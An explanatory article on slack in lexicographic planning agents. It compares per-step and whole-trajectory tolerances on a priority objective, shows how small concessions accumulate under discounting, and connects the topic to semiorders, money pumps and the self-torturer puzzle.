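# Per-step and whole-trajectory slack in lexicographic agents: how tolerated losses on a priority objective add up

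## What is slack, and what can it be applied to?

A lexicographic agent is a decision-maker, usually a computer program, that ranks its objectives and pursues a lower one only where this causes no loss on a higher one. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, comparing the first letters and going on to the second letters only if the first ones match. Slack is the amount of loss on the higher objective that the agent may accept for the sake of the lower one. For example, the designer of a delivery robot might rank avoiding collisions above speed but still allow the robot a very small extra risk of collision where that saves time. Avoiding collisions is then the *priority objective*, speed is the *secondary objective*, and a single choice that gives up some safety for some speed is a *concession*.

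Planning researchers have worked with ranked objectives since the 1970s. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added slack to the ranking and tried it on a car that can drive itself on some roads. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, give the example of a hybrid vehicle that is allowed to use a little more energy to switch engine modes less often. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used slack to limit the side effects of agents whose models leave out parts of the real world. In each case, somebody has to decide how much loss is tolerable and whether that limit applies to a single decision or to the whole course of action. The same number can permit very different conduct depending on which they choose.

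### Choices in sequence

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, what it still has to deliver), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, a number that scores each step. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state or, if the agent randomises, a probability to each action in each state. The *horizon* is the number of steps the process lasts. It may be fixed in advance or infinite, and in some models the process runs until the agent reaches a goal.

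The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. "Expect" here means an average over all the ways that chance events may turn out. In a process without end such a total could grow without limit, so modellers scale down later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. It averages over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability T(s, a, s′):

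Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Action values matter for slack because the difference between two of them is how much the agent loses by choosing the lower-valued action, including later consequences. An agent with two objectives has two reward functions and so two sets of values, V₁ and Q₁ for the priority objective and V₂ and Q₂ for the secondary one. Harms count as negative rewards, so for the robot, V₁ is minus the expected number of collisions.

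### From strict order to slack

Under strict lexicographic choice, the agent finds every policy that achieves the best possible V₁, then picks the one with the best V₂ among them. The lower objective only breaks ties, as *Multiobjective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* describes it. This is attractive because no gain in V₂ can justify a loss in V₁. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) argue that no straightforward single reward function can encode a ranking like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics without sometimes giving the agent an incentive to put a less important law first.

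A delivery robot can go round by the street or take a shortcut that saves a minute but adds 0.001 to the expected number of collisions, or one extra collision per thousand such trips on average. The robot faces this choice at every delivery, and taking the shortcut once doesn't change the risks at later deliveries. A strictly lexicographic robot that puts safety first would never take the shortcut, even if the added risk were one in a billion and the saving an hour, because any gain in safety, however small, beats any gain in speed. Exact ties in expected collisions will also be rare on real streets, so speed would hardly ever influence the route. Wray and colleagues likewise call the strict order too rigid to allow a large cost reduction in return for a minimal risk.

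The strict robot violates the continuity axiom of the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Roughly, the axiom requires that if a fast safe delivery is better than a slow safe one, and both are better than a collision, then some gamble between the fast delivery and the collision is exactly as good as the slow delivery. The strict robot prefers the slow delivery to any such gamble, however small the chance of collision. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an older result by Hausner that utilities become lexicographically ordered lists of numbers without this axiom.

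Slack keeps the two passes and changes the hand-over between them. After the agent has found the best V₁, it keeps every option that falls short of the best by no more than the tolerance, and picks from this larger set by V₂. In the experiments of Wray and colleagues, on road maps of ten American cities, an attentive driver wants above all to arrive quickly, with 10 seconds of slack on expected travel time so that the route can include more roads on which the car drives itself. When the driver is tired the order flips, and avoiding fatigue comes first. (The priority objective need not be safety, then. The machinery is the same whatever stands at the top.)

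Slack is measured from the best achievable result rather than set as a fixed standard. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning (2024)* gives the example of a traveller who accepts arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. A fixed standard such as "no more than 0.01 expected collisions a day" may be impossible to meet in a crowded district, but a limit of 0.01 above the lowest achievable number of expected collisions can always be met, because the safest policy meets it. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over models with fixed limits, which have no solution when a limit is too tight.

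Slack caps the loss on the priority objective but doesn't set how much the agent must gain in return. A robot whose tolerance covers the shortcut will take it to save a minute or even a second, because only speed matters within the tolerance. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of safety and speed trades them off at a fixed rate, but nothing caps the loss of safety, so a large enough saving in time would justify any risk.

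### The resemblance to moderate deontology

In ethics, deontology is the view that some choices are wrong because they break a moral norm, even when breaking it would do more good. Absolutist deontologists hold that the norm binds whatever the consequences, while moderate deontologists, also called threshold deontologists, hold that it binds until the consequences of obeying it are bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a person who may not torture an innocent to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies somewhere between. Cook (2017) notes in a thesis that perhaps the most common objection to absolutism is that it allows catastrophes that a single violation would have prevented. A strict lexicographic agent resembles the absolutist because no amount of the secondary good ever outweighs its priority,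 while an agent with slack resembles the moderate because its priority normally wins but can give way.

Slack resembles moderate deontology only loosely. The moderate deontologist's threshold concerns how bad the consequences of compliance would be, whereas slack concerns how large the breach is. A threshold deontologist, who permits a breach only to avert disaster, might well condemn a robot that runs a small extra risk to save one minute. Slack is closer to the "sliding scale" version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, on which a lesser wrong needs less to justify it (stepping on a snail needs less than stepping on a baby). Even that version requires a weighty enough reason for the breach. Slack is best taken as a model of one part of moderate deontology, the idea that a duty can be serious without forbidding every tiny infringement.

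Some planning researchers build moral theories into MDPs. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021), an agent optimises its task while following an ethical framework, such as prima facie duties. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories lexicographically and allows ties.

### Three places for the tolerance

Wray and colleagues use two symbols for slack, δ for the permitted deviation from the best overall value and η for the permitted deviation for a single change of action. Work on constrained planning offers another way to limit the total deviation.

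*Per-step slack* (η) looks at one decision at a time. In state s the agent may take any action a for which

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η

where a′ ranges over all the available actions. The left-hand side is the size of the concession: the priority value of the best action minus that of the action chosen, on the assumption that the agent proceeds as safely as it can afterwards. Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance of this kind on the action values in each state. The test is local. It needs no record of earlier concessions, and it comes out the same way whenever the agent returns to the same state.

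*Whole-trajectory slack* (δ) limits the total priority value that the agent gives up from the starting state s₀ onward. In its most common form it is an *expected budget*, a limit on the average loss:

V₁\*(s₀) − V₁(s₀) ≤ δ

Here V₁\* is the best achievable value and V₁ is the value of the policy the agent follows. Miura and colleagues define slack this way and describe a method by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein for enforcing it. A planner first solves for the priority objective alone, then optimises the secondary objective while keeping the expected priority total within δ of that optimum. The second step solves a *constrained MDP*, a model in which the planner maximises one expected total while keeping others within set limits. The formula doesn't restrict any particular decision, so the policy may make one large concession or many small ones, provided that the average loss stays within δ.

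An expected budget limits only the average total, so the actual total can be much higher. Suppose that nobody knows in advance how many orders the robot will get. It may take every shortcut in a busy period and run well past δ, because the quiet periods that might have happened instead bring the average down. A *pathwise budget* prevents this by requiring the total to stay within the limit in every course of events that has a nonzero probability. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits of this sort and defend them with the example of a car, whose driver is not helped by having enough fuel on average. Their agent must be within budget at every moment, including the end. For fuel, this is stricter than limiting only the final total, since a car could run out halfway and still show an acceptable total after a planned refill. Concessions are never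 negative, so their running total cannot fall, and a limit that holds at the end has held throughout.

McMahan and Zhu limit the costs that the agent actually incurs, but a pathwise budget for slack has to limit the risk it takes. Collisions come in whole numbers, so if the robot had to keep its actual collisions below, say, 0.05 on every possible path, it could take no route on which a collision was possible, which might rule out even the street. Instead, each shortcut adds 0.001 to a running total, whether or not the robot hits anything, and the total must stay within δ. The robot has to keep track of its *remaining budget*, which is δ minus the total so far.

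*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning (2024)* separates limits on cumulative cost from limits that must hold at each time step. The cumulative kind includes limits on the probability that the total exceeds a given figure. Such a probabilistic limit lies between an expected and a pathwise budget, because it allows some paths to exceed the figure but restricts how likely they are.

For the delivery robot, the choice between per-step and whole-trajectory slack depends on whether the risk taken on one delivery should limit the risk allowed on another. If the designer sets the per-step slack η at 0.001, the robot may take the shortcut on every delivery, however many there are, and the expected collisions add up. If η is 0.0009, the robot never takes it. With whole-trajectory slack, all the deliveries share one allowance, so the robot can use it on the trips where the shortcut saves the most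 time. Whether the robot may take a given shortcut then depends on what it has already done or plans to do later, and an agent that reconsiders partway may no longer want to follow its original plan. A moderate deontologist faces a similar choice about a person who runs many small risks, each acceptable alone, and has to decide whether the tolerance should apply to each decision or to everything the person does.

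## How do small losses at each step add up?

Per-step slack lets the delivery robot give up a little safety at every delivery, and each loss passes the test on its own. The total loss the designer has accepted depends on how these losses combine. Wray and colleagues give an algorithm that applies the test in every state, and they prove a limit on the resulting loss. But the limit applies to a discounted total, which can stay small while the number of collisions keeps growing.

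### Lexicographic value iteration

The algorithm extends value iteration, a standard way of solving an MDP that Richard Bellman published in 1957. Value iteration starts from a guess at the value of every state, often zero. It then goes through the states, works out the action values from the current guess, and makes the highest of them the state's new value:

V₁(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R₁(s, a, s′) + γV₁(s′)]

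Errors in the guess enter only through the term γV₁(s′), so each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The guesses therefore converge to the same values from any starting point, and the planner stops when a sweep no longer changes them noticeably.

Lexicographic value iteration does this once for each objective, in order of rank.

1. The planner runs value iteration on the priority objective with every action available. This gives the best achievable values V₁\*(s) and the action values Q₁\*(s, a).
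2. In each state the planner keeps the actions for which V₁\*(s) − Q₁\*(s, a) ≤ η and discards the rest.
3. The planner runs value iteration on the secondary objective, using only the kept actions. The finished policy takes the kept action with the highest Q₂ in each state.

With more than two objectives, the planner trims the surviving actions again after each pass. Suppose the robot could also take an alley that is faster than both the street and the shortcut but adds 0.005 to the expected number of collisions. With η = 0.001, step 2 discards the alley and keeps the other two, and step 3 picks the shortcut because it is faster than the street.

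On the ten city maps, the method took only 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as ordinary value iteration on a weighted sum of the objectives. If the ranking of objectives changes with the state, as it does when the driver tires, Wray and colleagues need a further assumption to prove that the values converge. They assume, roughly, that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed.

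The test in step 2 assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the present choice, but the finished policy makes more concessions later. Its real priority value is therefore lower than the value used in the test, and the size of the difference has to be worked out.

### The bound and the rule that follows from it

At the first step the agent gives up at most η. At the second it may give up another η, which discounting scales down to γη as seen from the start, and at the third γ²η. The total loss is then at most

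η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

Proposition 1 of Wray and colleagues shows that if an agent gives up at most η at each step, its total discounted loss is at most η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Their proof writes the policy's value as a nested expression and, starting from the innermost step, replaces each action value with the lowest value the test allows, which is the state's best value minus η. Each replacement subtracts another η, discounted for the steps before it. A shorter proof uses D, the largest loss from any state. The agent loses at most η now and at most D, discounted by γ, from the next step on, so D ≤ η + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ η/(1 − γ).

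A designer who wants to keep the total loss within δ can therefore set

η = (1 − γ)δ

With γ = 0.99, the agent may give up a hundredth of the whole allowance at each step. If the driving test used that discount factor, its 10 seconds of slack would allow a loss of a tenth of a second at each intersection. Wray and colleagues describe the rule as a worst-case guarantee and say that users can relax it in practice. The guarantee holds from every state, whereas whole-trajectory slack requires it only from the first.

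Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, reach the same rule from a different problem. They design systems that offer a doctor several treatments at each stage of an illness and leave the choice to the doctor. The overall result should stay close to the best possible whichever treatments the doctor picks. Their "conservative" rule keeps a treatment if its immediate reward, plus a fraction 1 − ε of the best future value, comes to at least 1 − ε of the best present value. They use a proportional tolerance but note that an absolute one works analogously. With an absolute tolerance δ, the condition is

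Q₁\*(s, a) − γδ ≥ V₁\*(s) − δ

and this rearranges to V₁\*(s) − Q₁\*(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ. So an agent with an allowance of δ sets γδ aside for the future and may spend the other (1 − γ)δ now. One step later, the reserve of γδ is worth δ again in that step's terms. The agent lives off interest and never runs down its capital, which is why the allowance lasts for ever.

### What the agent actually loses

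The bound rests on an exact equation, which reinforcement learning researchers call the performance difference lemma:

V₁\*(s₀) − V₁(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ (V₁\*(sₜ) − Q₁\*(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The left side is the total loss of the policy the agent follows. The right side is the sum of the agent's concessions, each discounted to the start and averaged over the trajectories this policy produces. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove this result for any two policies, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it to work by Howard in 1960.

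The proof needs only some cancelling. The concession at step t is, on average, V₁\*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV₁\*(sₜ₊₁), where rₜ is the priority reward at that step. Scale each concession by its discount and add them up:

[V₁\*(s₀) − r₀ − γV₁\*(s₁)] + [γV₁\*(s₁) − γr₁ − γ²V₁\*(s₂)] + …

Every value after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves V₁\*(s₀) minus the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects, and the average of that sum is V₁(s₀). Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, reaches the same result by applying a single step of this argument repeatedly.

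Because the equation is exact, it doesn't count any loss twice. Suppose the robot accepts an optional job in a crowded district, where even the safest route adds 0.0006 to the expected number of collisions. Ignoring one step's discount, accepting the job is a concession of 0.0006. If the robot then takes the safest route, it makes no further concession, even though the district is more dangerous than the rest of town. If it instead takes a route that adds another 0.0004, it makes a second concession, bringing the total to 0.001.

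The loss reaches the bound of η/(1 − γ) only if the agent gives up exactly η at every step, forever, because no term in the lemma's sum exceeds η. A robot with η = 0.001 reaches the bound if it gives up 0.001 on a shortcut at every delivery. If only one delivery in ten, at random, offers a shortcut, the discounted loss is a tenth of the bound. The loss is also below the bound where the available concessions are smaller than η, or where a riskier action is no faster and the agent has no reason to take it. Generous tolerances in states the agent rarely visits make little difference, because the average runs over the states that its own policy visits.

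How loose the bound is in practice depends on how many actions are nearly as good as the best one. In a small, randomly generated MDP, Milani Fard and Pineau found several acceptable actions per state even with tolerances of 1% to 3% of the total. They expect near-ties to be common in medicine too, where different treatments often have only slightly different results. An agent in such a setting will have many chances to give up a little of the priority objective.

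Milani Fard and Pineau also show how to compute the exact worst case, so a designer with a good model doesn't have to rely on the bound. The designer reverses the sign of the priority rewards and solves one ordinary MDP in which only the kept actions are available. The resulting policy is the worst that the tolerance permits, and reversing the sign of its value gives the lowest priority value the agent could end up with.

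If the worst-case loss is well within δ, the designer might want to permit more actions, but can't decide this separately for each state, because an extra action in one state uses up some of the tolerance available to others. Milani Fard and Pineau give an example with a 5% tolerance in which either of two additions to the permitted actions stays within the limit, but both together exceed it. Their methods for finding the largest permissible set take exponential time in the number of state-action pairs, although they could still solve problems with a few hundred pairs. The conservative rule avoids that search but does somewhat worse on the secondary objective.

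### What discounting hides

With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the rule limits the discounted loss to 0.1 collisions. A robot that takes the shortcut every time stays within this limit, but over 10,000 deliveries it causes 10 extra collisions on average.

They differ because discounting gives late deliveries very little weight. By the 1,001st delivery the discount has reached 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a collision then counts for roughly one 23,000th of a collision on the first delivery. The last 9,000 deliveries account for nine of the ten expected collisions but add only about four millionths of a collision to the discounted loss.

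The true figure would be 0.1 if there were a 1% chance after each delivery that the owner scraps the robot. The robot would then average 100 deliveries and 0.1 extra collisions, with no discounting needed. If the designer expects about 10,000 deliveries, the matching discount factor is 0.9999, and the bound for η = 0.001 rises to 10. Keeping the loss within 0.1 would then require η = 0.00001, at which the robot would never take the shortcut.

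But planners often choose γ for other reasons, such as keeping totals finite or making value iteration converge faster. Someone who picks 0.99 for convenience also decides how much harm the robot may do over its working life, probably without meaning to. It is hard to see why a pedestrian's injury should matter less because it happens on the 5,000th delivery, though discounting may be reasonable for money, which can earn interest.

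The expected number of collisions is also different from the chance that there is any collision at all. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the street to be free of risk and let each shortcut carry a 0.001 chance of one collision. If the risks are independent, the robot gets through n shortcuts unharmed with probability 0.999ⁿ. In general, for n independent risks of size p, the chance of at least one collision is

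1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Shortcuts taken | Expected collisions | Discounted loss (γ = 0.99) | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.100 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.100 | over 99.99% |

The *union bound* applies even when risks aren't independent. It limits the chance of at least one event to the sum of the separate chances. For 100 shortcuts it gives a limit of 10%, close to the exact figure for independent risks. For 1,000 it gives 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can be higher.

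The chance of at least one collision can be far below the union bound if many of the risks share a cause. Suppose one robot in a thousand has a faulty sensor and hits something on every shortcut, while the rest never hit anything. For a robot picked at random, each shortcut still carries a risk of 0.001, and the expected number of collisions over 10,000 shortcuts is still 10. But the chance of at least one collision stays at 0.1% however many shortcuts the robot takes. The per-step test gives the same result whether or not the risks share a cause, because it measures only the average loss from one decision. A designer who cares about the chance of any collision also has to know how the risks are correlated.

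### Fixed, unlimited and uncertain horizons

Without discounting, the lemma becomes a plain sum of the expected concessions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves this version for a process with a fixed number of steps H, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) uses the same cancelling of neighbouring terms. Since no concession exceeds η, the loss is at most

Hη

and the designer can keep it within δ by setting η = δ/H. Here H takes the place of 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.99 has the same limit as one that stops after 100 steps. H counts decisions, which need not be deliveries. If the robot chooses a turning at ten junctions on each trip and the tolerance applies to every choice, the limit is 10η per delivery.

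The limit of Hη can also be loose. Suppose the owner withdraws the robot after its first collision. The robot then reaches its second shortcut with probability 0.999, its third with probability 0.999², and so on, so the total loss under the lemma is 0.001 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + …). For n shortcuts, this sum equals 1 − 0.999ⁿ, the probability of at least one collision. The loss never exceeds 1, although Hη is 10 for 10,000 deliveries.

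If the process has no end and no discount, no fixed positive η guarantees that the total loss stays within a limit δ. An agent that gives up η at each step exceeds δ after a little more than δ/η steps. With a tolerance of one billionth and a limit of 0.1, that takes about 100 million steps, which is a long time for a delivery robot but not for software that makes thousands of decisions a second. A shrinking tolerance would limit the loss. For example, if it starts at η and halves at every step, the total never exceeds 2η. But the test then depends on the time as well as the state, so the robot may take a shortcut today that it has to refuse next week under identical conditions.

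Many planning problems run until the agent reaches a goal, as in the work of Miura and colleagues. By the lemma, the loss is at most η times the expected number of steps under the agent's own policy, but slack can increase that number. For example, a driver's priority might be travel time, with a per-step slack of one second, in a car that can wait in place for one second at a time. Waiting makes the trip exactly one second longer than leaving immediately by the fastest route, so it is within the slack, and the same is true a second later. If the secondary objective is to avoid fatigue and waiting causes none, the driver may never arrive.

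A finite limit δ on the priority loss over the whole trajectory rules out waiting forever when some policy always reaches the goal and never reaching it has an infinite priority cost. Miura and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an optimal policy exists that reaches the goal with certainty.

All of this assumes that losses on the priority objective add up. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, consider objectives for which only the worst step counts, such as the narrowest gap a robot must pass through. If the designer scored the delivery robot by the largest risk it takes on a trip, 10,000 shortcuts would score no worse than one. This scoring may suit a machine that fails if any gap is too narrow, but it is a poor measure of collisions because injuring ten people is worse than injuring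 one.

### When the agent isn't sure what state it is in

A robot with a poor camera may not know whether the shortcut is clear. Planners model this with a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent holds a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and updates it after every observation. Wray and Zilberstein's 2015 paper, *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, applies the per-step test to beliefs. The agent may take an action if the action's expected priority value under the current belief is within η of the best.

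A belief contains everything in the agent's past that is relevant to its future, so beliefs can replace states and the earlier proof still works with a few adjustments. The loss is again at most η/(1 − γ), and the rule is again η = (1 − γ)δ.

Computing the values is another matter, because there are infinitely many beliefs. Practical methods calculate values only for a sample of them, and this introduces an error. Wray and Zilberstein subtract a correction to allow for it:

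η = (1 − γ)δ − d(Rmax − Rmin) / (1 − γ)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest priority rewards for a single step, and d measures how far a belief can be from the nearest one in the sample, as the sum of the differences in probability. As the sample becomes denser, d shrinks and the formula approaches the original rule.

The correction can easily use up the whole tolerance. Suppose that in some state an action is certain to cause a collision, so that the rewards range from −1 to 0. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives η = 0.001 − 100d, which falls to zero once d reaches 0.00001. Keeping d below that takes about 100,000 sample beliefs if there are two possible states and billions if there are three. When the right-hand side is negative, even setting η to zero doesn't restore the guarantee, because the approximation error in the proof alone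 exceeds δ. In practice Wray and Zilberstein estimate d from the sampled beliefs alone, which is faster, but any error makes d too small and η too large. The version that people can run on larger problems therefore has a weaker guarantee than the exact method, which keeps the original one.

Errors in estimated values add up much as concessions do. Kakade and Langford cite a standard result for an agent that tries to improve its policy by choosing the actions with the highest estimated values. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the new policy can be worse than the old one by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and errors of 0.001, that is 0.198, almost twice the loss that a per-step slack of 0.001 allows. An agent with no slack can therefore lose more through small estimation errors than the robot loses by taking every shortcut it is allowed.

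## What is the loss measured against?

An agent can measure a loss against the best option it has now, the best option it had at the start, or its current level. The choice matters because accepting a loss can lower the reference point, and the agent then measures its next loss from there. Depending on the reference point, an agent with the same tolerance may stop after one small loss or keep accepting losses indefinitely.

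### Ten small steps

Suppose the delivery robot has eleven speed settings. At the slowest, it scores 10 for safety, its priority objective, and makes 20 deliveries a day. Each step up in speed lowers the safety score by 0.5 and adds two deliveries a day. The scores are certain, and the slack on safety is 0.5.

| Setting | Safety | Deliveries a day | Loss from the setting before | Loss from setting 0 |
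|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 24 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 5.0 | 40 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

If the robot measures the loss from the best of the eleven settings, it can accept only settings 0 and 1, and it picks 1 because it is faster. If it measures from its present setting, it can move from 0 to 1, then from 1 to 2, and so on up to 10. By then it has given up 5 points, ten times the slack, although it would have refused to go from 0 to 10 in one move. With more settings, the loss would keep growing.

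The per-step test measures loss from the best value still achievable, so whether it stops losses from adding up depends on whether the robot can go back. Suppose only the robot's final setting counts. If the robot can slow down again at any time, the best achievable value stays at 10, so settling at setting 2 gives up 1.0 and fails the test. If every change of speed is permanent, the best achievable value at setting 1 is only 9.5, so moving on to setting 2 gives up 0.5 and passes the test. The robot may then take every step. Whole-trajectory slack measures loss from the best value achievable at the start, which no later choice can lower. With δ = 0.5, the robot stops at setting 1 in both cases.

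### Lexicographic semiorders

Economists and psychologists studied a similar rule long before anyone used it in a robot. Theories of preference generally assume that indifference is *transitive*, meaning that someone who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption because people can't detect every difference in value. In a well-known example, 401 cups of coffee range from one cube of sugar to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last.

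A *semiorder* ranks one option above another only if it is better by more than a just noticeable difference. A semiorder alone produces no cycle of preferences, because two noticeable improvements always add up to a noticeable improvement. Cycles can occur when a second objective decides between options that differ by no more than the threshold. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores aren't perfectly reliable. The employer picks the higher-scoring of two applicants if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one.

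Write ε for the threshold, and suppose three applicants score as follows:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

The employer prefers x to y because their intelligence scores differ by no more than ε and x has more experience. The employer prefers y to z for the same reason. But z scores 2ε higher than x on intelligence, so the employer prefers z to x, and the preferences form a cycle. The robot's preferences also form a cycle if it compares speed settings in pairs. It prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and setting 0 to setting 2.

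The employer ignores a gap of 3 IQ points because it may be a measurement error, whereas the robot's half-point of safety is a real loss that the designer has agreed to accept. In both cases, the gaps can add up over repeated steps. Ten steps of 3 IQ points make a gap of 30, which is too large to be a plausible measurement error.

A gradual threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Tversky considers a rule that takes the difference between two options on each objective, applies a function for that objective to set how much the difference counts, and adds up the results. He proves that with three or more objectives, preferences are transitive only if all the functions are linear, which makes the rule an ordinary sum of values. With two objectives, transitivity requires the functions to be the same apart from a change of units. A robot that plays down small losses of safety but not small gains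 in speed will therefore have cyclic preferences among some options.

### Do people choose this way?

Tversky tested whether he could reliably produce such cycles in real choices. In his first experiment, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose between two gambles at a time from a set of five. Each gamble paid a prize if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc. From the first gamble to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, and the average winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the size of the black sector. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and pick the bigger prize, but to pick the better chance when the gambles were far apart.

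Eight students showed this pattern in a preliminary session and came back for five weekly sessions, where they faced each pair 20 times. One took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but preferred the $5.00 gamble to the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and in five cases a statistical test rejected transitivity at the 5% level. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. Tversky also gave 36 other students different versions of the gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, as expected if larger steps exceed more people's thresholds.

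In the second experiment, another 36 students chose between college applicants, with intellectual ability as the most important quality. Tversky tested 15 of the students further, using profiles fitted to each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples of applicants produced a cycle. Transitive preferences with some random variation would have produced about 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%. One student called the rule a reasonable way to make choices after hearing it explained.

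These results don't show how common the rule is, since Tversky selected students who already seemed to follow it. The cycles themselves are also disputed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to a statistical analysis that didn't allow participants to have different true preference orders. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder. The rule may therefore describe people poorly, but a computer program follows whatever rule its designer writes, and if that rule compares options in pairs with slack, the cycles follow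 logically.

### The money pump

Cyclic preferences expose an agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look worthwhile to the agent but together return it to where it started, with less money. Suppose a supplier charges the robot a small part of its earnings for every change of speed setting, and the robot compares each new setting with its present one. It pays to move from setting 0 to 1, and again from 1 to 2, because each move brings two more deliveries a day. The supplier then offers to restore setting 0. The robot pays a third time, because the change gains a full point of safety, which is more than the slack. It has now paid three fees to return to setting 0, and the supplier can repeat the cycle.

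Agents with ranked objectives are unusually easy to exploit on that last trade. They will accept any loss on the secondary objective in exchange for a safety gain larger than the slack, so the supplier can ask for everything the robot has earned.

The cycle disappears if the robot considers settings 0, 1 and 2 together and measures loss from the safest of them. It then discards setting 2 and chooses setting 1. But if it considers each offer separately, it compares only two settings at a time, and measuring from the safer of the two gives the same answers as pairwise comparison, so the pump still works. To escape the pump, the robot has to know which offers are coming and include them in its action values. It then buys the move to setting 1 and declines the move to setting 2, because it foresees that it would have to pay to return to setting 0.

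### Slack that depends on the menu

When loss is measured from the best available option, removing an option the robot wouldn't choose can change its choice. From settings 0, 1 and 2, the robot chooses setting 1. If somebody removes setting 0, setting 1 becomes the safest remaining option, and the robot chooses setting 2. This violates *contraction consistency*, the principle that an option chosen from a large menu should remain the choice from any smaller menu that still contains it. People sometimes break such principles too. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found systematic violations in choices between lotteries, though they designed the lotteries around a probability paradox unrelated to slack.

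One can reasonably defend the robot, because slack is supposed to limit avoidable loss, and comparison with the safest available option shows how much of the loss is avoidable. If the city closes the safest street, it makes no sense to hold the robot to the risk it would have run there.

Because the loss is measured from the best available option, whoever decides what counts as an option also controls the lowest level of safety the robot will accept. An owner who wants faster deliveries can disable the slowest setting, and the robot will accept less safety with the same slack. Including an option that nobody wants can have the opposite effect. A robot that stays in its depot hits no one, so if the designer counts staying there as an option, even the safest delivery is a loss of safety, and a small slack may keep the robot indoors all day. If the designer leaves that option out, the loss is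 measured from the safest delivery instead.

### The self-torturer

A money pump requires someone to offer a way back, but *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a choice without one. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with a dial that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week, the wearer may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000. Nobody can turn it down again. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each increase seems to bring money with no added pain. But the high settings are agony, and a wearer who reached them would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

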